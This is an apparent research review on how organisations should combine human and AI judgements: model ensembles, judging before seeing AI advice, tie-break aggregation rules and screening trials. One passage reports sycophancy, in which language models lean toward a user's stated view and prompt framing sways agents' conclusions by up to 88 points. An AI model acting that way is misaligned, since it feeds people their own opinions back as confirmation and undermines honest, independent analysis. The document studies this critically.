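Other tests point the same way:

- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On tasks with checkable answers, combining them rarely beat the best one, and any gains came from models that failed on different questions.
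- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best model 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

An organisation may not know in advance which model is best, so a vote can still protect it from picking a poor one.

For forecasts, Spiro found a still higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, which would make the three equivalent to 1.2 independent opinions. But this figure exaggerates how much the models share faults. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. By this definition, two people who gave every coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a mistake.

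Using several AI models is more useful for finding analytical options than for voting on answers. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, 34 of 35 Codex agents measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of 150 Claude agents. An analyst who ran both would probably discover that volume can be measured in more than one way. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Several AI systems looked for analytical choices that could change published findings, and for 41 of the 55 affected findings, only one system identified the problem.

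However, more warnings don't always give analysts more insight. An expert examined ten of the most serious-looking cases in that project and, in nine of them, found no defensible alternative that would have made an important difference. Analysts still have to judge which alternatives are worth taking seriously.

### When convergence is an improvement

If one method is better than the others, analysts should converge on it. Many differences between human teams come from mistakes or outdated habits, and an AI that removed them would make analyses more alike and more accurate. Some of the variety among AI agents is also not worth keeping, since Bertran and colleagues' auditor rejected about a fifth of the agents' runs even with neutral instructions.

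Greater individual accuracy can make up for lost independence. Suppose five analysts make errors with a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.2. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Now suppose AI reduces the standard deviation of each analyst's errors to 7 points but raises the correlation to 0.6. The five analysts are then equivalent to 1.5 independent analysts instead of 2.8, yet the standard deviation of their average's error falls slightly, to 5.8 points. If the correlation rose to 0.8, that figure would be 6.4 points, worse than without AI.

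Even in the favourable case, a manager could read much more certainty into the analysts' closer agreement than is justified. The spread among the five estimates would fall by half, from a standard deviation of 8.9 points to 4.4, but their average would become only 4 percent more accurate.

The benefit also depends on why analysts or agents converge. After the first round, Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87 percent then switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the agents had been recognising a better measure, most would have moved in the same direction. On market efficiency, most did move in the same direction, with 71 percent of the agents that had used autocorrelation switching to the variance ratios in the top-rated reports. Gao and Xiao attribute both sets of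 switches to imitation.

There is also little sign yet that AI's preferred methods are generally better than those of human researchers. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), AI reanalysis came close to the original result in 65 percent of studies and human reanalysis in 66 percent. Coming close to a published result does not prove a method right, but a clearly better analyst might have produced a larger gap between the two rates.

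Future AI systems may not narrow the range of methods. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) suggests that more capable systems could deliberately vary their assumptions and methods. Gao and Xiao have built an early version of such a system, in which one agent lists every analytical choice in a published paper and another judges which options are defensible. Across ten papers, the second agent rated 952 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The typical cost was $56 per paper.

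This could remove poor methods while keeping reasonable alternatives. But in three of the ten papers, the agent rated the original researchers' main choice invalid. If a whole profession relied on one model for such ratings, and the model wrongly rated a good method invalid, everyone's analysis would leave out that method.

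## Does writing down a view before seeing the AI's answer help?

When many analysts consult the same model, what each of them knew beforehand can disappear from their reports. The simplest remedy is for each analyst to record a judgement before opening the AI's answer. To do this, they have to work through the evidence themselves. The record also shows what they thought before the AI's answer could influence them, so it can be compared with their final judgement to measure that influence.

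In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely examine each AI recommendation closely, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Doctors have tried to break similar habits with cognitive forcing functions, steps at the moment of decision that make them stop and think, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out. Asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's answer is another such step.

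Writing down a view first also carries a risk, because an analyst who records a wrong view may defend it against an AI that is right. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision, partly because they have put effort into it and partly because they favour evidence for what they already believe. Those who do reverse a decision tend to regret it more, even when the outcome improves.

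### Correct judgements that did not last

Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders in an experiment with 150 Spanish adults from an online panel. Each participant read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

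The advice-first group saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement on a new screen. The judge-first group gave their own judgement, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the direction of the statements.

| | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
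| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 66.2% (before seeing the rating) | 36.8% (after seeing it) |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 35.1% (before seeing the ratings) | 63.2% (after seeing them) |

The first row shows that seeing a wrong AI rating lowered accuracy, but not that judging first prevented this. The judge-first group had not yet seen the AI's rating, so the row compares people without AI to people who had just seen a wrong answer. Once the judge-first group saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43.2 percent, and the remaining 9-point gap between the groups could easily be chance.

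Few participants adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the judge-first group, 49 of the 74 people were right before they saw it. Afterwards, 32 of the 74 gave the right answer, 10 agreed with the AI and 32 chose "medium". The wrong rating seems to have made people doubt a correct judgement more often than it convinced them of the opposite.

The third row has the same limitation as the first. Agudo and colleagues do not report how accurate the group that judged first was after seeing the correct ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether judging first led people to reject good advice.

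In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong on three. This time participants gave their own judgement of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. For the cases with wrong ratings, the averages were:

| Witness statements pointed to | Judge-first, before the wrong rating | Advice-first, after the wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
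| Innocence | 18 | 28 |
| Guilt | 80 | 71 |

The wrong ratings apparently moved people's judgements by about 10 points, but the average stayed on the correct side. Correct ratings moved them by only 2 to 4 points, probably because the evidence already made the answer obvious. When participants confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, the order again made almost no difference: 31 percent of the judge-first group and 30 percent of the advice-first group changed all three wrong ratings to the right answer.

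Judging first preserved an accurate record in both experiments but did little to improve the final decision. An organisation that keeps only the final decision would lose most of the benefit. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should provide a second opinion and another person or a committee should settle disagreements. Their participants were laypeople judging fictional cases, so professionals with more at stake might hold on to a correct judgement more firmly.

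### Other experiments with laypeople

An earlier experiment by Green and Chen (2019) was more favourable to judging first. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made an estimate, saw an algorithm's assessment and then made a final estimate were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first or never saw it. However, Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal and report that their own similar experiment in 2021 found no difference in accuracy between the two orders.

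Buçinca and colleagues tested judging first and two other ways of making people think. They asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute for it. A simulated AI suggested substitutes, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the right ingredient. Some workers saw its suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to make their own choices first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

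| Workers who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs that made people think recovered less than half of the accuracy that workers lost when the AI was wrong. They also seem to have made workers about 5 points less accurate when the AI was right. The gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by about 5 points, but it rose by only 1.

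The results combine all three designs, so they do not show how much judging first contributed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three. They also found that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so such designs could be hard to introduce where staff can avoid them.

### Radiologists who seldom changed their answers

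Professionals may hold to their first judgement so firmly that the AI's answers have almost no effect on it. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine 40 X-rays of dogs each and decide which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them after seeing the AI's.

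Those eight made 10,560 judgements and revised 70 of them, equivalent to about 5 percent of the cases in which they and the AI disagreed. The answer key was the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, and the key is therefore most reliable, the two groups were correct at these rates:

| | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|
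| AI right | 94% | 96% |
| AI wrong | 66% | 62% |

The judge-first group followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its correct ones, although differences this small could be due to chance in a group of 19. If these rates are accurate and the AI is right on 94 of every 100 findings, as it was across the whole experiment, judging first would prevent about 0.2 errors per 100 findings and add about 1.9. It would reduce the total number of errors only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, judging first could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer did at least eight times as much harm as ignoring a right one.

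The order mattered mainly for less urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed with it in 76 percent of answers if they saw its advice first, compared with 65 percent if they judged first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into these urgent findings. If so, judging first helps least when professionals are already careful.

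Radiologists who judged first took about as long as those who saw the AI's advice first, an average of about 190 seconds per image. But judging first seemed to make them less curious about disagreements with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the advice-first group. They also found the AI useful for 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent.

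### What a record of first answers reveals

In a more recent experiment, people made better use of an AI when they judged first. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 laypeople in Germany whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The study used a real AI that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Each participant judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start, and 40 where they judged first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

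Participants in the judge-first design switched in 44 percent of disagreements. They kept 84 percent of their correct first answers and 41 percent of their incorrect ones, so they were fairly good at telling when to hold firm. The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report translate into these figures per 1,000 decisions:

| First answers | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
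| Participant and AI both right | 827 | 827 | 0 |
| Participant right, AI wrong | 56 | 47 | 9 |
| Participant wrong, AI right | 98 | 58 | 40 |
| Participant and AI both wrong | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 932 | 68 |

Participants were right 883 times per 1,000 before seeing the AI's answer and 932 times afterwards. A simple formula separates the sources of that accuracy:

final accuracy = share where both are right + (share where they disagree × share of disagreements resolved correctly)

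Here that is 0.827 + (0.154 × 0.68), or about 0.932. An organisation that records first answers can calculate each part once the true answers are known. If its analysts resolve few disagreements correctly, they need help deciding when to trust the AI. If the analysts and the AI are often wrong together, better handling of disagreements will not help. An organisation that shows analysts the AI's advice first has no first answers, so it cannot tell these problems apart.

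In the judge-first design, people rejected the AI's correct answer 40 times per 1,000 decisions, compared with 56 when its answer was on screen from the start. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. People who judged first did reject a larger share of the correct advice they saw, but they saw advice only when they had already disagreed with it. That share therefore excludes the easy cases, where almost everyone accepts a correct answer.

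When participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, they ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer slightly more often: 28 times per 1,000, compared with 21 when they saw the advice first. In 19 of those 28 cases, they had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. Overall accuracy was similar in both designs, and the small advantage for judging first was not statistically significant.

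### Tasks in which advice-first did better

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, report two medical experiments in which participants were clearly more accurate when they saw the AI's advice before recording a view than when they recorded a view first. In one, 14 radiologists used a simulated AI to classify 240 knee MRI scans, half in each order. In the other, 44 medical professionals, each randomly assigned to one order, read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

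The table compares overall accuracy in these experiments with the results for dogs' X-rays and face matching.

| Task | AI alone | Judge-first | Advice-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs' X-rays (Fogliato and colleagues) | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Face matching (Kokje and colleagues) | 92.5% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Knee MRI scans (Cabitza and colleagues) | 80% | 77% | 84% |
| ECGs (Cabitza and colleagues) | 70% | 66% | 82% |

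When the radiologists in the MRI experiment judged first, they were right 76 percent of the time before seeing the AI's answer, so they gained only 1 percentage point from seeing it. The two orders used different scans, and some of the gap could come from one set being harder. That explanation does not apply to the ECG experiment, but its participants included many people with little expertise, who were right only 54 percent of the time unaided. Writing down an answer first can do more harm when people are often wrong, because they may stick to their wrong answers.

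Cabitza and colleagues conclude that none of five ways of combining people and AI is best for every task. One of the five, a tie-breaking procedure, did best in three of their four sets of cases. In both of their direct comparisons, people who judged a case before seeing the AI's answer did worse than those who saw the answer first. In two further experiments, everyone judged first. Accuracy rose from 79 to 88 percent for orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays, but only from 77 to 80 percent for specialists and trainees assessing endoscopy videos. The endoscopy group would have done slightly better by accepting every AI answer.

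The order may also make no difference. Introzzi, in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people's accuracy improved by a similar amount whether they judged before or after seeing the AI's answer, and that they relied on the AI to a similar extent. Across these experiments, the evidence that judging first improves final accuracy is weak, but there is a much stronger case for it as a way to obtain an independent human judgement, provided the organisation uses that judgement.

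### Why commitment held in some experiments and not in others

The veterinary radiologists changed only 5 percent of their first answers. In Anthropic's farming trial, by contrast, participants who had already taken a side switched in 60 percent of the cases where the agent opposed them. That figure comes from roughly two dozen cases, so the underlying rate could be the same as the 44 percent among the face-matching participants. The small sample doesn't explain the much larger gap between the farming trial and the radiologists.

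The quality of the advice may explain part of the difference. According to the answer key, only 52 percent of the findings the veterinary AI flagged were present, so radiologists had good reason to doubt its flags. The farming agent never proposed an option that an analyst could recognise as wrong.

The agent could also give arguments, while the veterinary tool displayed only a label and a confidence score. A radiologist who disagreed with a label had no new reason to change their mind. Arguments can persuade people, but none of these experiments compared the same advice with and without arguments for people who had already committed to an answer. The workers who judged first in the meal experiment saw explanations, but the published results do not separate them from workers who used the other two designs.

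The lack of a known correct answer may also matter. Unlike a radiologist who abandons a correct diagnosis, an analyst who switches from one defensible measure of productivity to another has lost nothing that anyone can measure. The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues offers some indirect support, since people who had made a first estimate took more advice on subjective or uncertain questions. But it compared different kinds of questions across many experiments and did not test an AI agent's advice on professional judgement calls.

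Finally, a remark in a chat may be easier to abandon than a recorded judgement. The radiologists had entered a formal answer for every finding, while some of the farming analysts may only have mentioned a preference. No experiment here compares remarks with recorded judgements. The courtroom experiment suggests that recording a judgement is not enough to protect it, since many participants gave up a correct recorded judgement after seeing a label with no supporting argument.

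One experiment could test the last two explanations, the tool and the form of commitment. Researchers could have some analysts record a choice and others mention it in chat, then vary whether the agent argues against that choice or only states its own preference. Until someone runs this experiment, an organisation should not assume that writing down a view first will protect analysts' judgement from a persuasive agent.

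### What to write down

A first judgement is more informative if it includes a probability or a confidence level. In the second courtroom experiment, the wrong ratings shifted people's judgements by about 10 points without changing the average verdict. A form with only "guilty" and "not guilty" would not have recorded most of that shift. Recording confidence can also show the AI's influence when the person and the AI agree. An analyst might be 60 percent sure that a company will default, see that the AI predicts the same, and become 90 percent sure. The analyst's answer has not changed, but a bank might now refuse a loan that it would have approved. Cabitza and colleagues include such changes in confidence when they measure reliance on AI.

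An analyst's confidence after seeing the AI's answer is a less reliable guide to whether they were right to switch. Kokje and colleagues found that people who correctly rejected the AI's advice were more confident than people whose final answer was wrong, but people who correctly abandoned a wrong answer were not.

Recording reasons also helps. Many participants in the farming trial explained their choices with the agent's arguments, and a few lines written beforehand would have helped show which of those arguments they had already thought of themselves. Fogliato and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a related safeguard that would require radiologists to explain their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding.

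The record should include at least one rival hypothesis, because people can anchor on their own first answer. A credit analyst who attributes a company's missed payment to falling sales might also note that a one-off tax bill could explain it, and say what evidence would distinguish the two. Buçinca and colleagues include asking someone to rule out an alternative in their list of forcing functions used in medicine. None of the experiments on the order of work tested whether recording a rival hypothesis makes people more willing to accept correct AI advice, so the recommendation is based on what psychologists know about anchoring and on the fact that the step takes little effort.

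### Keeping the view out of the prompt

An analyst who judges first can still make the AI's answer less independent by telling it their view. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) reports that advice improves accuracy most when advisers form independent judgements, and that people sometimes anchor human advisers by sharing preliminary conclusions when they ask for advice. The analyst then hears their own opinion back and may mistake it for confirmation.

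Language models can also favour a view that the user has stated, a tendency called sycophancy. Experiments differ on how much a prompt can sway an AI agent's analysis. In the immigration experiment, telling coding agents that they believed in the hypothesis barely changed their estimates. But *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports that framing had a large effect when agents analysed whether an exposure, such as alcohol, affects disease risk. With GLM-5.2, the share of runs reaching a particular conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between a framing that fitted prior expectations and one that opposed them.

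That gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the variables measured after the exposure. The experiment suggests that a prompt should be specific about the question but leave out the expected answer, although it did not test what happens when users state their own opinion.

An intelligence analyst who thinks a troop movement is an exercise can give the AI the dates, units and locations and ask what could explain them. Asking "Do you agree that this is an exercise?" invites agreement. After recording the AI's first answer, the analyst can share the view and ask for the strongest objections to it.

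This is a problem for one of the proposals that followed the farming trial, which was to have the agent ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. The analyst would have to think first, but the agent would learn which answer the analyst preferred. Having the analyst record the view on a separate form that the agent cannot read would avoid the problem.

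## Is it better to collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them?

An analyst who records a view and then sees the AI's answer still has to decide which to trust, and people often decide badly. Independent aggregation takes that decision away from the analyst by using a fixed rule to combine the two separate judgements.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, test a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree, which works for questions with two possible answers:

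1. One person and the AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer judges the case, and that person's answer is final.

Suppose a credit analyst expects a company to default and the AI does not. A second analyst then reads the file from scratch, and the bank adopts that analyst's answer. This way, at least one person always supports the final decision, which matters where law or policy forbids leaving it to a machine.

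### The arithmetic of a tie-break

If each person is right with probability pH, the AI is right with probability pAI, and their errors are unrelated, the tree's accuracy is:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the AI is wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person is wrong. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 77 percent, the sum is 0.5390 + 0.1127 + 0.1617, so the tree is right 81.3 percent of the time. The second person has to make a judgement whenever exactly one of the first person and the AI is right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.23 + 0.3 × 0.77 = 39.2 percent of cases.

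The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but it skips the last vote when the first two agree. It needs an average of 1.39 people per case. A majority vote of three equally accurate people needs an average of 2.42, even if the third votes only to break ties, and it is right less often than the tree, 78.4 percent of the time.

Majority voting can be less accurate than a very good AI alone, because two people can outvote it. The formula simplifies to pH² + 2pH(1 − pH)·pAI, which is 0.49 + 0.42·pAI for people who are right 70 percent of the time. The tree is then more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 84.5 percent of the time. Even with a perfect AI, the tree would be right only 91 percent of the time, because both people would be wrong in the other 9 percent of cases.

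In practice, errors overlap, which makes it even harder to beat the AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. It therefore suits organisations that want a person to back every decision, or whose AI is no better than their staff.

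### Ten datasets, replayed

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out what the tree would have concluded for every pair, and compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice.

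The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 5.3. Many of the participants were laypeople who judged hotel reviews, news headlines or the risk that an offender would be rearrested. Four datasets came from medical professionals, and the gains there were mostly smaller than the pooled figure:

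| Task | Gain over AI advice, in points | 95% interval | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| Skin lesions, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Colonoscopy videos, 10 experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy videos, 11 less experienced doctors | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |

Berger and colleagues report that the tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases across the ten datasets, although their supplement gives the 20 percent shown here for the colonoscopy experts. The tree therefore used more labour than the single advised person it outperformed. The comparison doesn't show whether giving the extra hours to a second advised person would help as much.

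People who were less accurate without AI gained more from the tree. Its advantage over AI advice was 8 points when the first person came from the weakest third, 3.2 points for the middle third and 1.9 points for the strongest. The weakest group's gain rose to 17 points when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but with a tie-breaker from the weakest third, all three groups did slightly worse than with AI advice.

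An organisation could therefore have junior staff judge every case and use its best people only for the disagreements. The 17-point figure is probably too high, though, because Berger and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy without AI, apparently on the same judgements that they then fed into the tree. Someone who made lucky guesses on those cases would look like both a strong performer and a good tie-breaker.

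### Why the tree does better

The tree performs better because it makes more use of the AI's correct answers, not because it protects people from the AI's errors.

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, advised people gave up their own wrong answer only 34 percent of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, advised people kept their own right answer 80 percent of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47 percent of the time. Per 1,000 decisions, that works out as follows:

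| | Disagreements | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| AI wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

The tie-breakers judged each case without seeing the AI's answer, so greater trust in AI cannot explain their choices. When the AI is right, a person judging the case afresh is usually right too. An advised person, however, has their own answer to defend. In three of the datasets, people recorded that answer just before they saw the AI's. The veterinary radiologists worked in the same order and hardly ever changed their minds. People who saw the advice first might have accepted more of it.

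The 47 percent figure shows that the tie-breakers' errors were related to the AI's. If the errors had been independent, tie-breakers would have been about as accurate on the AI's mistakes as on other cases. Instead they did slightly worse than chance, presumably because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible faults in advised people. One is an inability to tell good advice from bad, and the other is a general reluctance to accept advice. They count accepting correct opposing advice as a hit and accepting wrong opposing advice as a false alarm, then calculate:

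discrimination d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A d′ of 0 means that someone accepts good and bad advice equally often, and a positive c means that they tend to reject advice. The average hit rate of 34 percent and false-alarm rate of 20 percent give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. So people could tell good advice from bad only weakly, and they rejected too much of both.

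In the example where people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 77 percent, people with those acceptance rates would be right 74.6 percent of the time after advice, which is worse than the AI alone. To match the tree's 81.3 percent without accepting more bad advice, they would have to accept 63 percent of the correct advice that contradicted their own judgement.

The remedy depends on whether the bigger problem is that people accept too little advice or that they can't tell when the AI is wrong. In the hotel-review task, where the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent, people could have matched or beaten the tree just by accepting more advice. In a task on book reviews, where people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent, they would have needed a much better sense of when the AI was wrong to close the gap.

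### When the AI's rare errors matter most

The tree is a poor choice for an organisation that mainly wants people to catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people who had AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working without AI. It was more accurate overall than people with AI advice because it beat them by 10.4 points when the AI was right, which was 77 percent of the time.

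Those figures imply a gain of about 8.0 correct decisions per 100 from the cases the AI got right and a loss of about 2.7 from the cases it got wrong. The advantage disappears if each mistake added does about three times as much harm as each one avoided. An intelligence service might be in that position if its AI handles routine military movements well but misreads the unusual ones that precede an attack. If the averages from these datasets applied, a tie-breaker would side with the AI more than half the time even when the analyst had recognised such a case.

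Replacing a person with an AI can mean missing things that people would have caught. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that one human reader and an AI detected more cancers overall than two human readers, but missed 40 that the two human readers had found, 35 of which were high-risk.

If the organisation worries more about one type of error than the other, it can adjust the AI's threshold. A bank that worries most about missed defaults could set the AI to predict default in every case, so that the tree clears a borrower only when both analysts do. If the AI never predicts default, the tree flags a borrower only when both analysts do. Settings in between trade missed defaults against false alarms. Changing the threshold would not help with AI errors in both directions. For those, the bank could record every overruled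 analyst's reasons and have a committee read those from the cases with the most at stake.

### A rival design that automates the easy cases

In the August 2026 version of *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky find that collecting people's judgements and combining them with the AI's adds almost nothing to a well-designed system of advice. This seems to conflict with the case for the tree.

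Their method relies on what they call a sufficient statistic, the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing the AI's estimate, measured for every possible estimate. If that probability depends only on the estimate shown, a designer can use it to predict the accuracy of many systems without testing each one.

The economists asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, so they clearly had or could find information that the estimate did not reflect. When GPT-4o was confident, people would have done better to copy its answer. The best design therefore uses the AI's answer when its probability is below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and gives people the remaining statements along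 with the AI's estimate. A second experiment with 2,000 new participants tested the predictions.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimate | 74.9% |
| A statistical formula that combines the person's and the AI's probabilities | 75.3% |

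The claim that collecting people's judgements adds little is based on the formula in the last row, which beats the best design by only 0.4 points. But the formula beats ordinary advice by more, about 2 points when the economists use the same data for both. The two research groups therefore agree that people who see an AI's advice make too little use of it, but they propose different remedies. The economists let the AI decide the cases where people would wrongly override it, while Berger and colleagues bring in a second person. An organisation can use the economists' design only if it can let an AI decide some cases alone.

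The formula also used less information than the tree, because it had only one person's judgement per case, whereas a tie-breaker adds new evidence. Participants gave their probabilities after seeing the AI's, so their judgements were not independent. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50 percent chance, although the economists estimate that the reduced effort did only modest harm. The participants were also laypeople, and a doctor who knows a patient's history might have more to add.

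Hiding the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements that went to people lowered overall accuracy by just 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organisation in a similar position that wants its analysts to think for themselves could have them judge the hard cases without AI and lose almost no accuracy.

Better AI weakens the case for both designs, at least on accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search classified 86.4 percent of the same kind of statements correctly. The economists predict that their best design would still send 13.9 percent of statements to people but raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The tree would do worse than the AI alone. If people are right 68.9 percent of the time, the tree would be right 84.5 percent of the time, even if the people's and the AI's errors were unrelated, and it would need a second person for 36 percent of statements.

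### What happens when people break the ties in practice

The people in the ten datasets didn't know that their answers might be used in a tree. Staff who know that agreement with the AI settles a case might check less carefully, or quietly consult the AI first to avoid a dispute. If a formula averages probabilities, an analyst who thinks a default is 70 percent likely might report 95 percent to pull the average toward their view. A yes-or-no vote leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration.

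The closest thing to a realistic test comes from British breast screening, where two people usually read each mammogram and others arbitrate if they disagree. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with Google's AI for past mammograms from about 45,600 women. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it. Unlike the tree's tie-breakers, they could see the AI's marks and the first reader's opinion.

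The final decisions were about as accurate as with two human readers. Arbitrations rose by 53 percent, but total reading time fell by 40 percent, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. This saved time because screening already uses two readers. A bank or an intelligence service that now assigns one analyst per case would spend extra time on arbitration without saving any on readings.

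Arbitration also discarded most of the AI's additional detections. Among 371 cancers that doctors found only later, either between screening rounds or at the next round, the first reader or the AI had flagged about 33 percent. After arbitration, that share fell to 8 percent, compared with 6 percent when both readers were human. Across all types of cancer, the arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls. Their scepticism was often reasonable, because they also rightly overruled 74 percent of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, and in many of the 93 cases the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast.

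Hiding the AI's marks from the arbitrators would probably not have helped them catch many of these cancers. The two original readers, who worked without AI, had together flagged only about 14 percent of them. A tie-breaker without AI can confirm only what a person can see, so the decision tree wastes the AI's answer when the AI detects signs that people miss.

One alternative is to have people make their first judgements independently and see the AI's evidence later. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), two or three human readers reached a decision without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recalling a woman whom the AI had flagged, a panel of senior readers reviewed the regions the AI had marked. An intelligence service could similarly have a panel examine the specific reports behind an AI's warning after analysts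 had dismissed the threat.

### Beyond yes-or-no questions

Berger and colleagues tested the tree only on questions with two answers, where it is obvious whether a person and an AI agree. Open-ended questions need a way to match answers that use different words. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,133 written medical cases by converting free-text diagnoses from physicians and five language models into standard medical codes. Each diagnosis earned points based on its place on a contributor's list and that contributor's past accuracy, and the diagnoses with the most points formed the combined list.

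The combined lists were more accurate than those of individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only physicians or only models. Most of the models beat the average physician, but when a model left out the correct diagnosis, a physician included it 30 to 38 percent of the time. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so physicians may have less to add to newer ones. The method also needs past cases with known answers to set the weights.

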